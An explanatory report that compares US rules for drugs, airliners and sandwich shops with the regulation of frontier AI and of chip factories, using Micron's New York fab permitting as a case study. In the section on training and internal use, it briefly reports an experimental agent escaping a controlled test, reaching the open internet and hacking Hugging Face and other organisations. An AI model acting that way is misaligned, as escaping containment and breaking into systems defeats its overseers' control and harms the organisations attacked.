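# Are AI development and chipmaking unregulated? The rules that apply, compared with drugs, aircraft and food

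## What does it mean to call an industry unregulated?

Regulation consists of the binding rules governments set for people and companies, along with the permits, inspectors, courts and fines that enforce them. Most industries that can injure the public have rules specific to them. People disagree about whether artificial intelligence does. The dispute is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models. The dispute also covers software engineering in general and the companies that make the chips frontier models run on.

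### Sandwiches, drugs and aircraft

The comparison with sandwiches goes back at least to September 2023. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked an audience at the CogX festival in London whether they would board a plane that nobody had tested. "Even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems," he added. Taylor (2023), in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree*, also reported that Russell wanted governments to ban certain behaviors, such as an AI system copying itself or breaking into someone else's computer. They would pull an offending system from the market immediately and fine its developer 10% of annual revenue.

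Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has since expanded the remark into a story about a sandwich shop. In the version he told at Davos in January 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026), a café owner cannot sell a first sandwich until a health inspector has checked the kitchen, but an owner caught with 53 rats could lawfully sell chatbot "girlfriends" to 12-year-olds or start building superintelligence instead. In a July interview, Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he changed the number of rats to 18 and added that the owner could release an AI that makes bioweapons for terrorists. Tegmark wants AI companies to show that a system does not cause such harms before they release it, much as a drug company must run a clinical trial before selling a drug.

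In August 2024, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, compared AI with drugs and aircraft while arguing for SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed the following month. "We cannot let corporations grade their own homework," wrote Bengio (2024) in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an op-ed that the office of the bill's sponsor helped to arrange. He added that nobody accepts this in pharmaceuticals, aerospace or food safety. The bill was much milder than drug law. It relied on developers to assess their own risks and carry out basic safety tests, and it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

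### "No AI exemption"

The opposing claim is that AI companies already answer to many laws. On April 25, 2023, officials from four US agencies issued a joint statement on automated systems. The agencies were the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. According to the statement, "existing legal authorities apply" to such systems (quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal agencies issue joint statement on potential for unlawful bias and discrimination*, 2023). Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's press release that day, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books" (FTC, 2023).

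Khan, by then out of office, made the point again in a post on September 13, 2026, amid a surge of public alarm about AI. She wrote that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous, unvetted or defective products (Wright, 2026, *A Reminder From Lina Khan*). She cited a 1934 Supreme Court decision about a candy maker, which held that a company competes unfairly when it forces its rivals either to lose business or to adopt a practice they have strong moral reasons to avoid, even if the practice is not a crime. On Khan's reading, that could cover an AI developer that does something dangerous knowing that its competitors may feel compelled to follow. She then wrote an op-ed about existing laws, with a headline ending "Use Them," and discussed it with NPR (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply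 to AI*).

People with very different aims make this argument. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout accuses AI companies of seeking new arrangements, such as their own regulator and federal law that overrides state laws, to escape the existing ones. Chisholm's *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (2026) makes the free-market case in its title. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, issued a memorandum in February 2026 explaining how each of the state's civil rights, privacy, consumer protection and antitrust statutes applies to AI, according to Buchalter's *States Do Not Need an AI Law to Enforce AI* (2026).

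### Bits and atoms

An older claim covers all software. In October 2014 the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, complained of an "extraordinary regulatory double standard", saying the United States had outlawed nearly everything in the world of atoms and left the world of bits more or less alone. R Street Institute's *Peter Thiel, Rachel Carson, and Regulatory Double Standards* traces the remark to a debate on religion and modernity. By "bits" Thiel means computers and the internet, and by "atoms" he means everything physical, such as aircraft, energy and medicine.

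Thiel made this argument more fully in *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, the first episode of the economist Tyler Cowen's interview series, Conversations with Tyler. "Bits were unregulated and atoms were regulated," he said. He estimated that starting a software company costs perhaps $100,000, while getting a new drug past the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) costs something like a billion. He asked listeners to imagine the FDA demanding a double-blind study to prove that a video game was not addictive or bad for the brain.

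Thiel and Tegmark describe much the same gap in regulation but disagree about which side of it is the problem. Thiel thought heavy rules on physical industries helped to explain why progress had slowed in transport, energy and medicine, though he allowed that there were many causes. Tegmark thinks the problem is that AI is regulated too lightly.

### Six instruments

Much of this quarrel comes from the word "unregulated." Russell wanted penalties for forbidden behavior, Tegmark wants a gate that a product must pass, and Bengio was defending a legal duty to test with no gate at all. Khan was talking about prosecutors. A person could agree with all four about the facts and still not know whether to call the industry regulated. It helps to break regulation down into the instruments that governments use:

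- Approval before release: a company may not sell a product until a regulator has judged the evidence and said yes. A new prescription drug needs the FDA's approval.
- Licensing of people or sites: a person, company or place needs permission to carry on an activity at all. An airline pilot needs a license to fly passengers.
- Continuing standards with inspection: rules bind a business for as long as it operates, and officials can come and look. A health inspector who finds rats can close a kitchen.
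- Compulsory disclosure and incident reporting: a company must publish certain documents, or tell the government when something goes wrong, but needs nobody's consent to proceed. New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and to report incidents of critical harm within 72 hours of discovery, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).
- Liability after harm: victims or public officials take a company to court over damage it has done. A driver whose brakes failed sues the carmaker.
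- Trade control: goods, software or technology may not go to certain countries or buyers without government permission. A US company needs a license to ship certain advanced chips to China.

These differ in who has to prove what. Under approval before release, the company must show that its product is acceptable before it can go on the market. Under liability, the company may release the product first, and the injured person or the prosecutor has to prove the case afterwards. R Street's essay describes a similar reversal in environmental law since the 1970s, which made businesses reduce hazards before anyone had strong proof of harm.

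Rules also differ in whom they cover. Some apply to a single trade or product, as airworthiness rules apply to aircraft, while general laws apply to every business. The FTC Act's ban on "unfair or deceptive" conduct, for example, covers both sandwich shops and AI companies. Some general laws apply before any harm occurs, and a factory of almost any kind may need a pollution permit before construction starts. But most of the laws Khan and the state attorneys general have in mind are enforced through investigations and lawsuits. Morgan Lewis' *AI Enforcement Accelerates as Federal Policy Stalls and States Step In* (2026) describes federal agencies relying on existing statutes in the absence of a comprehensive AI law, while private plaintiffs try out new theories of liability.

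How far a general law reaches depends partly on who interprets it. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, dissented in 2024 when the agency penalized Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He thought that punishing a developer because other people might misuse a multipurpose tool stretched the agency's authority. In mid-2026, Ferguson's FTC proposed a policy statement under which AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they secretly skew their systems' answers for ideological ends. Zweifel-Keegan reported in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that by October consumer protection liability extended to what a company's autonomous AI agents do, though criminal hacking laws might not.

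### From training run to customer

A rule also has to apply at some stage, and a frontier model has roughly four: research and training, internal use, release, and use by customers.

Developers start with small experiments to settle a model's design and its data. In the main training run, a program running on many thousands of chips in a data center feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, code and images. The model repeatedly predicts a missing or upcoming piece, and after each batch of predictions the program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called model weights, to improve the next ones. The weights and the design together make up the working model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and carry out long tasks such as programming. Lawmakers who want a rule to cover only the largest models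 usually set a threshold in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common threshold in American laws is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

Once a model works, the company's employees can test it, write software with it and run experiments with it before any outsider sees it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an experimental agent, a model that pursues a task over many steps on its own, had escaped from what was meant to be a controlled test. Tegmark said on Democracy Now! that the agent worked on its task for four and a half days, got onto the open internet and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and several other organizations. OpenAI was not selling the agent, so a rule that takes effect when a product goes on sale would not have applied to it.

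Developers release models in two main ways. Most leading US developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can alter or withdraw the model later. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. Bengio stressed that publishing the weights cannot be undone, and pointed to an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, against its developer's terms of use.

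Customers then build the model into their own products and decisions, as when a bank screens loan applications or an employer sorts résumés. The four agencies' 2023 statement was mostly about this last stage, since it dealt with bias in credit, housing and employment. Khan's 2026 version also covers earlier stages, referring to companies "creating and releasing" dangerous products. Tegmark's version of the sandwich comparison is about the moment of release.

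### From design to data center

Chipmaking involves more physical steps. A design company such as Nvidia uses specialized software to lay out a chip's billions of transistors, then usually sends the finished design to another firm for manufacture, most often TSMC in Taiwan. The manufacturer runs a fab, a factory that builds chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines coat the wafer with light-sensitive material, project the circuit pattern onto it, etch away unwanted material and deposit new material, repeating the cycle layer by layer over several months. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced projection machines. Workers and machines then cut the wafer into chips, test them and package the good ones, typically with fast memory alongside. Server makers and cloud companies buy the packaged chips for data centers.

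Chip factories use toxic gases, acids and a lot of water, so rules on pollution and worker safety apply to them, even though R Street's essay groups semiconductors with software on the intangible side of Thiel's divide. Trade controls can also stop chip design software, manufacturing machines or finished chips from crossing a border. In some circumstances they can cover technical knowledge that an engineer shares with a foreign colleague in the same building.

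"Regulated" can mean any of six instruments, at any of these points, so the claims about sandwiches and exemptions need a more exact test. For each activity, we need to find out which of the instruments exist in law and which of them a government or a court has used. The activities are training a model, using it internally, releasing it, writing ordinary software, running a fab and selling a chip.

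## What must a drug, an aircraft and a sandwich shop clear before reaching the public?

In the United States, the FDA judges the evidence for each new drug. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design, the factory that builds it and the people who fly and repair it. Food officials mostly inspect kitchens and factories, and seldom judge a food before it goes on sale.

### A new drug

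A company with a promising compound first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to a person, the company must send the FDA an investigational new drug application, with the animal results, a description of how it makes the compound and a plan for the first trial. The agency has 30 days to review it, according to Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*, a University of Florida training guide. If the FDA raises no objection, the trial can go ahead without its explicit approval, but an institutional review board must approve who may take part, what doses they get and how long the study lasts. The board, a panel of scientists and non-scientists at a hospital or research institution, also makes sure that participants understand the risks and have consented, as the FDA explains.

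Trials usually run in three phases, each larger than the last. In 2021, the trade association BIO and two data firms calculated the times and success rates below from drug programs of the previous decade.

| Stage | Main question | Typical number of people | Average time | Share that advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe enough to go on, and at what dose? | 20 to 80, often healthy volunteers | 2.3 years | 52% |
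| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work in patients? | A few dozen to 300 | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Do the benefits outweigh the risks in a large group? | Several hundred to 3,000 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| FDA review | Is the evidence good enough for sale? | None | 1.3 years | 91% |

Multiplied together, those rates mean that about 8% of drugs entering Phase 1 reach the market. Those that do take 10.5 years on average. Friends of Cancer Research's *Drug Approval Process* gives an average of 8.5 years, even though it starts counting earlier, at laboratory discovery. Most drugs that fail do so long before the FDA makes a final decision, because the results disappoint or the company stops funding them. The agency approves about nine in ten applications it receives, so its power lies mainly in the trials that companies must run before they can apply.

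Thiel's estimate of about a billion dollars for a new drug was reasonable. RAND researchers who studied 38 drugs approved in 2019 put the median cost at $708 million and the mean at $1.3 billion, including failed projects and the cost of tying up capital for years. Direct spending on the typical successful drug was about $150 million. An older, much-quoted estimate from Tufts University was $2.6 billion.

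The application to sell a drug contains the trial results, the proposed label and manufacturing details. Companies can send the FDA portions as they become ready. Under a 1992 law, companies pay fees toward the reviews, and the FDA has agreed to time frames in return. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million. For a new compound, the agency takes 60 days to decide whether the file is complete, then aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six. In June 2025 it announced vouchers meant to cut the review to one or two months for drugs it considers national priorities. FDA inspectors may visit the factory and some of the trial sites before the decision. If the evidence or the factory falls short, the agency sends a letter listing the problems, and the company can fix them and resubmit.

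After approval, the company must still report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning about them and keep its factories open to inspection. The FDA can order further studies, require new warnings or withdraw its approval.

Even so, some uses of drugs don't go through the full process. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a use the FDA never reviewed. For serious diseases, the agency can also approve a drug on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, and let the company confirm later that patients live longer or feel better.

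For the first three decades of federal drug law, companies could sell drugs without anyone's permission. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabeled products, but officials had to prove a violation after the goods were on sale. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved an antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. The company had checked the mixture's flavor and appearance but not its toxicity. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Selling an untested drug was legal, so the FDA had to seize the remaining stock on the ground that the name "elixir" falsely implied the product contained alcohol.

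A 1938 law then made companies show that a new drug was safe before they sold it, but an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not object in time. In 1960 a company applied under this rule to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data. Abroad, it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. In October 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe.

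### An airliner

A new airliner needs three certificates before it can carry passengers. A type certificate is the FAA's approval of the design of the aircraft and all its parts, and a production certificate lets the manufacturer build copies, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how approval rules might work for AI. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

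The type certificate takes the longest. The manufacturer and the FAA first settle which safety standards apply, including special conditions for features that existing rules do not cover. They then agree on how the company will show that it meets each standard, through calculations, ground tests or flight tests. In one test, a full load of people must get out of the cabin within 90 seconds using only half the exits. The FAA has said the process usually takes five to nine years for a new type and three to five for a new version of an existing one. It can take longer. Boeing launched the 777X, a new version of its 777, in 2013, and in October 2025 it postponed the first delivery to 2027.

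An aircraft maker that fails a test normally changes the design and repeats the test, so problems tend to cause delay and expense, and aircraft have no equivalent of the 8% success rate for drugs. The cost of certification is hard to isolate because manufacturers would do much of the testing anyway.

Pilots and mechanics need certificates too. An airline pilot generally needs 1,500 hours of flight time, with lower minimums for military pilots and graduates of some aviation degrees. Congress set that standard after a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people. Airline pilots must also pass regular medical examinations and qualify separately on each type of large aircraft. Mechanics need 18 months of practical experience to qualify on either airframes or engines, or 30 months for both, unless they attend an approved school. They then take written, oral and practical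 tests. The airline also needs a certificate to operate.

Every crash must be investigated, and the operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately. The board is independent of the FAA. It publishes a finding of probable cause and makes recommendations, which the FAA can decline to adopt. Courts cannot use the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages, which keeps the investigation separate from disputes over who pays. If the FAA accepts that a design is dangerously faulty, it can issue a directive that every owner must obey before flying again.

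Federal control of aviation began with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which put the Commerce Department in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. More than 30 pilots died flying mail for the Post Office between 1918 and 1927. The young industry itself wanted federal rules because its reputation for danger kept customers away, and no single disaster prompted the act. Mark and Scher trace the FAA to the 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon, which killed 128 people. Congress created the agency two years later.

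#### Delegation and the 737 MAX

Much of this checking falls to the manufacturers' own employees. Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization program, a company such as Boeing chooses and pays the staff who examine designs and tests on the agency's behalf. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that FAA designees, both individuals and companies, did more than 90% of certification work. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators in March 2019 that bringing the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees.

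Elwell was testifying because of the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA had approved it in March 2017, five years after Boeing applied, as a new version of an aircraft first certified in the 1960s. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 a faulty reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the pilots could not regain control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

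An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not properly understood MCAS, partly because information about it was scattered across many documents. Boeing had made the software more powerful late in the design, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. In September 2020, the House transportation committee blamed faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees doing work on the FAA's behalf said they perceived potential undue pressure. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge.

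The inquiries criticized how the FAA had supervised delegation, but Congress kept the practice. A December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve the individual manufacturers' employees who act for it, and penalizes managers who interfere with them. The FAA also grounded the MAX in the United States for 20 months. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and it did not let Boeing issue some of them again until September 2025. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing to producing 38 of the aircraft a month, and kept that limit until October 2025, when it raised it to 42.

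So "the FAA approved it" can mean that a Boeing employee checked it under rules the FAA wrote. Bengio's remark that nobody in aerospace accepts companies grading their own homework is therefore too simple. Still, this system is much stricter than letting a company judge itself, because the FAA decides what to delegate and can take the authority back.

### A sandwich shop

Cities, counties and states license ordinary sandwich shops; no federal agency does. They mostly use rules based on the FDA's Food Code, a model that has no legal force until a state or local government makes it law. At the end of 2025, the FDA counted 14 states in which at least one agency's rules matched the edition then current, and a new edition came out in 2026. The exact requirements therefore depend on where the shop is.

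An owner who follows the model Code goes through these steps:

1. Before building or converting the premises, the owner sends the health department a plan showing the menu, layout, equipment and materials.
2. At least 30 days before opening, the owner applies for a permit.
3. An inspector visits to see that the finished kitchen matches the plan and meets the rules on matters such as hot water, refrigeration and pests.
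4. The person in charge must be a certified food protection manager, which means passing an accredited exam, though local officials can exempt low-risk shops.
5. Once the shop is open, an inspector returns at least every six months, unless the department sets its schedule by risk.

The whole process usually takes weeks or months, and the permit tends to cost hundreds of dollars. An inspector who finds an imminent danger, such as a sewage backup or a serious infestation, can close the shop immediately.

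Tegmark's story is broadly right on this point, and the café owner with 53 rats could not open. But the inspector approves the kitchen, and nobody reviews the recipe or requires a trial of the sandwich, except for a few risky processes such as curing meat or vacuum-packing some foods. In the terms used earlier, the shop faces licensing of a site and continuing standards with inspection, while a drug faces approval before release.

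According to Morrison Foerster's *FDA Releases 2026 Food Code* (2026), the new Code adds a requirement that permit holders keep a written policy on sick employees. Within four years of local adoption, most establishments must also have a written food safety system and follow it whenever they are open. An FDA study of delis offers some evidence that management matters. Delis with a certified manager in charge had significantly better-developed safety systems, according to Food Safety News' *FDA releases report on foodborne illness risk factors in delis* (2021). That does not prove that certification made the difference, since well-run delis may be more likely to pay for it.

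These local rules matter because many outbreaks are linked to places like sandwich shops. CDC's *About Restaurant Food Safety* reports about 800 foodborne disease outbreaks a year nationally, more than half of them associated with restaurants, delis, banquet halls, schools and other institutions.

### One slice of bread or two

A factory that wraps ham sandwiches for sale in other states comes under federal law, but which agency regulates it depends on the type of sandwich. According to the FDA's guidance on meat, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulates open-face meat sandwiches and the FDA regulates closed ones, except those in packaged dinners, which the USDA regulates. A USDA directive, FSIS's *Inspection of Closed-Face Sandwiches for Export to Canada* (2019), treats a sandwich as closed when the meat or poultry has bread both above and below it, and counts a biscuit or bun as bread.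 Under the directive, the FDA also regulates sandwiches made with pancakes or waffles.

The USDA inspected makers of open-face sandwiches every day, while the FDA inspected makers of closed ones about once every five years, although the risks were the same. *US Food Safety Is Broken* (Marco, 2007), a consumer blog post, reprinted a 2007 passage in which GAO complained about this. GAO's *Food Safety and Quality* (1992) had already used the same example as evidence that inspections depended more on each agency's legislation than on the danger of the food.

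Canadian food inspectors audited the American system in 2013 and insisted on written hazard plans and controls for *Listeria*, a dangerous bacterium, in closed-face sandwiches imported from the United States. Producers who want to export to Canada can therefore pay for USDA inspection. Under the directive, USDA inspectors review a plant's sanitation on days when it makes sandwiches for Canada, but they are not to do these checks on sandwiches intended only for Americans.

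### Ingredients that companies clear themselves

A 1958 law requires food additives to have FDA approval before use, but exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS) for their intended use. The exemption made sense for salt and vinegar, but companies can also apply it to new ingredients, using experts they have chosen and paid. PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026) reported that for nearly 70 years, companies have been able to decide an ingredient is GRAS and start selling it without informing the FDA.

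The FDA can still act after an ingredient reaches the public. In 2022, about 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil product from Daily Harvest. The company suspected one ingredient, tara flour, which the FDA had never evaluated for use in food. In 2024 the FDA concluded that tara flour did not qualify as "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS).

In August 2026 the government proposed making companies notify the FDA whenever they decide that a new use of a substance is GRAS. Companies would still judge safety themselves (Beach (2026), *Health department announces plans for GRAS substances and ultra-processed foods*). FDA officials repeated in an October webinar that qualifying substances would remain exempt from approval (Sherman (2026), *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*). The Center for Science in the Public Interest,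 a consumer group, called the proposal an important step but objected that it leaves out the thousands of chemicals already in food (CSPI (2026)). If the rule takes effect, companies will have to disclose new GRAS ingredients that they can now introduce without notice, but they still won't need approval before release.

### Inspections that do not happen

The FDA regulates the factories and farms that produce most food other than meat and poultry, but its enforcement lags well behind the law. After deadly outbreaks from spinach, cantaloupe and other produce, Congress passed the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, which requires the FDA to inspect high-risk American food facilities at least every three years and the rest at least every five. GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, published in January 2025, found that the agency missed those targets in every fiscal year from 2018 to 2023.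 In 2019 it failed to inspect about 7% of the high-risk facilities that were due. In 2021, after the pandemic had kept inspectors at home, it missed 49% of the high-risk facilities and nearly 74% of the others that were due.

Even these figures overstate how many inspections the FDA completed. Nearly one in three of the domestic inspections it counted toward its targets was an attempt that the inspector could not complete, often because the facility had closed. The health department's inspector general reported in June 2025 that inspectors find significant violations at only 1% to 2% of facilities each year, and that for most of these violations the FDA did not return on time to check that the company had fixed them (HHS OIG's *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2025)).

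Imported food gets much less attention. The FDA reads the 2011 law as requiring 19,200 foreign inspections a year, but it averaged 917 a year between 2018 and 2023, about 5% of the target. FDA officials told GAO that the target was unrealistic. The agency carried out 1,140 foreign inspections in fiscal 2025, down 17% from the year before (Perrone, 2026, *‘The agency just can’t achieve what is required’*).

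Perrone wrote during a national outbreak of cyclospora, a parasite that causes diarrhea. *FDA announces plan to address Cyclospora on fresh produce* (Beach, 2026) reports that the outbreak sickened almost 13,000 people, put 560 in hospital and killed two. The FDA blamed iceberg lettuce from a Taylor Farms site in Mexico. Its inspectors had last visited the farm in 2019 and took about a month to get there after the recall. It is uncertain whether an earlier inspection would have caught the problem. Mexican authorities say they found no contamination at the site, and the FDA retracted one positive test, though it remains confident about the source.

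The 2011 law requires food companies themselves to identify and control the hazards in their plants, and it lets the FDA shut a dangerous facility by suspending its registration. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, who want independent audits of AI companies, rank food supply chains among the systems that get more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). But nobody can say how much illness the law has prevented. By January 2026 the FDA had completed 41 of the 46 requirements that GAO identified in the law, but it had not set up a process to measure whether its main rules were working, according to GAO's *Food Safety* (2026). One unfinished requirement is a system for tracing contaminated food back to its source, which officials now expect to have in place by July 2028.

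## What rules govern chip factories and data centers?

American law treats a chip factory like any other large industrial plant. The factory needs permits for its air emissions, wastewater and land use, many of them before construction. These rules protect neighbors, rivers and workers, and don't regulate what the finished chips can do.

### Three years of permits in Clay, New York

Micron, an American maker of memory chips, plans to build four chip factories in the town of Clay, near Syracuse. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2025) lists at least 25 major permits, approvals and consultations for the factories and the utilities that will serve them. Micron needed a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers because it will destroy about 193 acres of federally protected wetlands. It must create at least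 two acres of wetland for each acre lost. It also needed New York's permission to harm protected species.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Micron announces the project |
| June 2023 | It applies to the county development agency that owns the site |
| December 2023 | The county agency settles what the state-law environmental review must cover |
| March 2024 | Federal environmental review begins |
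| March 2025 | Micron applies for its air permit |
| June 2025 | Agencies publish the draft environmental statement for comment |
| November 2025 | The county agency adopts the final statement |
| December 2025 | The state issues nine permits covering wetlands, wildlife and water quality, and the Commerce Department approves the project |
| January 2026 | Micron breaks ground |
| By July 2026 | The state has issued air and wastewater permits |
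| 2030 | Micron expects the first fab to start operating |

Micron waited three years and three months between announcement and groundbreaking, and permitting continued after that. In June 2026 the state's Department of Environmental Conservation gave notice of an application for two stormwater dams (NYSDEC, 2026).

Opponents who think the process went too fast sued on the day of the groundbreaking. In their *Verified Petition* (2026), Neighbors for a Better Micron and Jobs to Move America complained that the public had 47 days to comment on a draft of more than 700 pages, with some 22,000 pages of supporting material. According to the petition, Micron took about a year to prepare that draft. Permits explain only part of the wait for chips. When Micron pushed back its schedule in November 2025, it blamed how long new fabs take to build in the United States, according to WRVO (2025).

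Taiwan and South Korea have built chip factories faster than the United States. In a 2021 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, John VerWey calculated that factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 736 days from the start of construction to production in the United States, 654 in Taiwan and 620 in South Korea. Those figures leave out the years before construction, a period that can also be long in South Korea. SK Hynix announced a huge chip complex in Yongin in February 2019 but did not start building the first factory until February 2025, after disputes that included one with a neighboring city over water.

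### Air and water

Five chemicals make up more than 90% of the hazardous air pollution from chip factories, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a summary by the Environmental Protection Agency. They are hydrochloric acid, hydrogen fluoride, methanol, xylene and a group of solvents called glycol ethers.

The federal air standard for chip factories, subpart BBBBB of part 63 in the environmental regulations, dates from 2003. It applies to plants that could emit 10 tons a year of any one hazardous pollutant, or 25 tons of all of them combined, with their pollution controls running. These plants must remove 98% of the organic pollutants from their process exhaust and 95% of the inorganic ones, or keep them below set concentrations. They must also test their equipment and send regulators a report twice a year (eCFR's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Semiconductor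 Manufacturing* (2003)).

The 2003 standard may not have applied to any fab for years. In about 2022, EPA's *NESHAP for Semiconductor Manufacturing (40 CFR Part 63, Subpart BBBBB) (Renewal)* stated that no fab operating in the United States was large enough to fall under it, and that nobody was planning one that would be. Smaller emitters still need state air permits or registrations. Micron's first two fabs and their supporting equipment would emit 92.2 tons of hazardous pollutants a year, according to EPA's *Micron New York Semiconductor Manufacturing*, and the company's proposed permit conditions apply the 2003 standard.

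The state examined Micron's air application closely and sent it back as incomplete seven weeks after receiving it. In one dispute, NYSDEC's *Notice of Incomplete Application* (2025) required Micron to include hydrogen fluoride when modeling whether the air outside the fence would meet the state's fluoride standard, because breathing fluorides can damage bones and teeth. Micron sent revisions in June and July.

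Federal wastewater limits for fabs are older still. eCFR's *Electrical and Electronic Components Point Source Category* (1983) caps the combined concentration of about 30 toxic organic chemicals at 1.37 milligrams per liter on any day. A fab that discharges directly into a river must also meet limits on fluoride and acidity. One that sends its water to a public treatment plant, as Micron will, has to meet only the toxic organics limit under this rule, although the plant's operator can impose others. With regulators' approval, a company can skip testing for toxic organics if it follows an approved plan for handling solvents and certifies that it has not dumped any.

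The 1983 rule does not limit PFAS, a family of persistent fluorine-based chemicals that chipmakers use in light-sensitive coatings, seals and cooling fluids. The groups opposing Micron filed a second lawsuit on July 31, 2026, over its air and wastewater permits. They say the wastewater permit requires Micron to monitor PFAS but sets no limits on them, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Micron lawsuit reignites fight over New York fab*.

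Permits do not always prevent spills. In January 2022 Samsung found that its chip factory in Austin, Texas, had been leaking acidic waste into a stormwater pond, possibly for more than three months. City staff estimated the leak at up to 763,000 gallons and found almost nothing alive in the stream below the pond.

Hazardous waste comes under a separate federal law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976. A fab must identify its hazardous waste, label it and track each shipment to a licensed disposal site. A large producer can normally keep the waste for no more than 90 days without a storage permit.

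### New chemicals, workers and toxic gases

In chipmaking, the rule closest to drug approval covers new chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical. Since 2016, the agency has had to make a finding on the chemical's risks before production can start. The supplier usually has to file the notice, but the rule also affects which chemicals fabs can use. In June 2025, Micron told the state in its *Response to NOIA Comments* (2025) that alternative heat-transfer fluids were still under EPA review. That September, the EPA said it would prioritize new chemicals for data centers and their components.

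The original 1976 law let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without the review. Chipmakers phased out PFOS and PFOA, two of the most notorious PFAS, over roughly two decades, according to their trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024).

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets exposure limits and can inspect any chip factory, but it has no standard specifically for chipmaking. Plants that keep large quantities of certain dangerous chemicals must analyze what could go wrong and plan for it. The threshold is 100 pounds for arsine and phosphine, two very poisonous gases used to alter silicon's electrical properties.

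Fire codes are more specific. The International Fire Code, a model that states and cities adopt much as they adopt the Food Code, has a chapter on semiconductor factories. Highly toxic gases generally have to stay in ventilated cabinets, with detectors that shut off the supply automatically and equipment that treats leaking gas before it reaches the open air. A local fire official checks the plans and the finished building. For people who live next to a factory, the gas rules may be the most important ones, since a ruptured cylinder could kill within minutes.

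### The 2024 exemption and the conditions on CHIPS money

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to subsidize American chip factories. Federal funding can trigger a review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. NEPA does not forbid harmful projects, but the study can take years and opponents can sue over its quality.

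Congress removed many subsidized fabs from this process in October 2024. Under U.S. Congress' *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2024), CHIPS funding does not by itself trigger a NEPA review if the project meets any one of these conditions:

- Work on it began by the end of 2024.
- The funding is a loan or a loan guarantee.
- Grants cover no more than 10% of its cost.

The law also exempts some expansions of existing plants from detailed review. According to the World Economic Forum's *What's in the new Building Chips in America Act* (2024), supporters wanted faster approvals, while critics said the law removed an important environmental safeguard.

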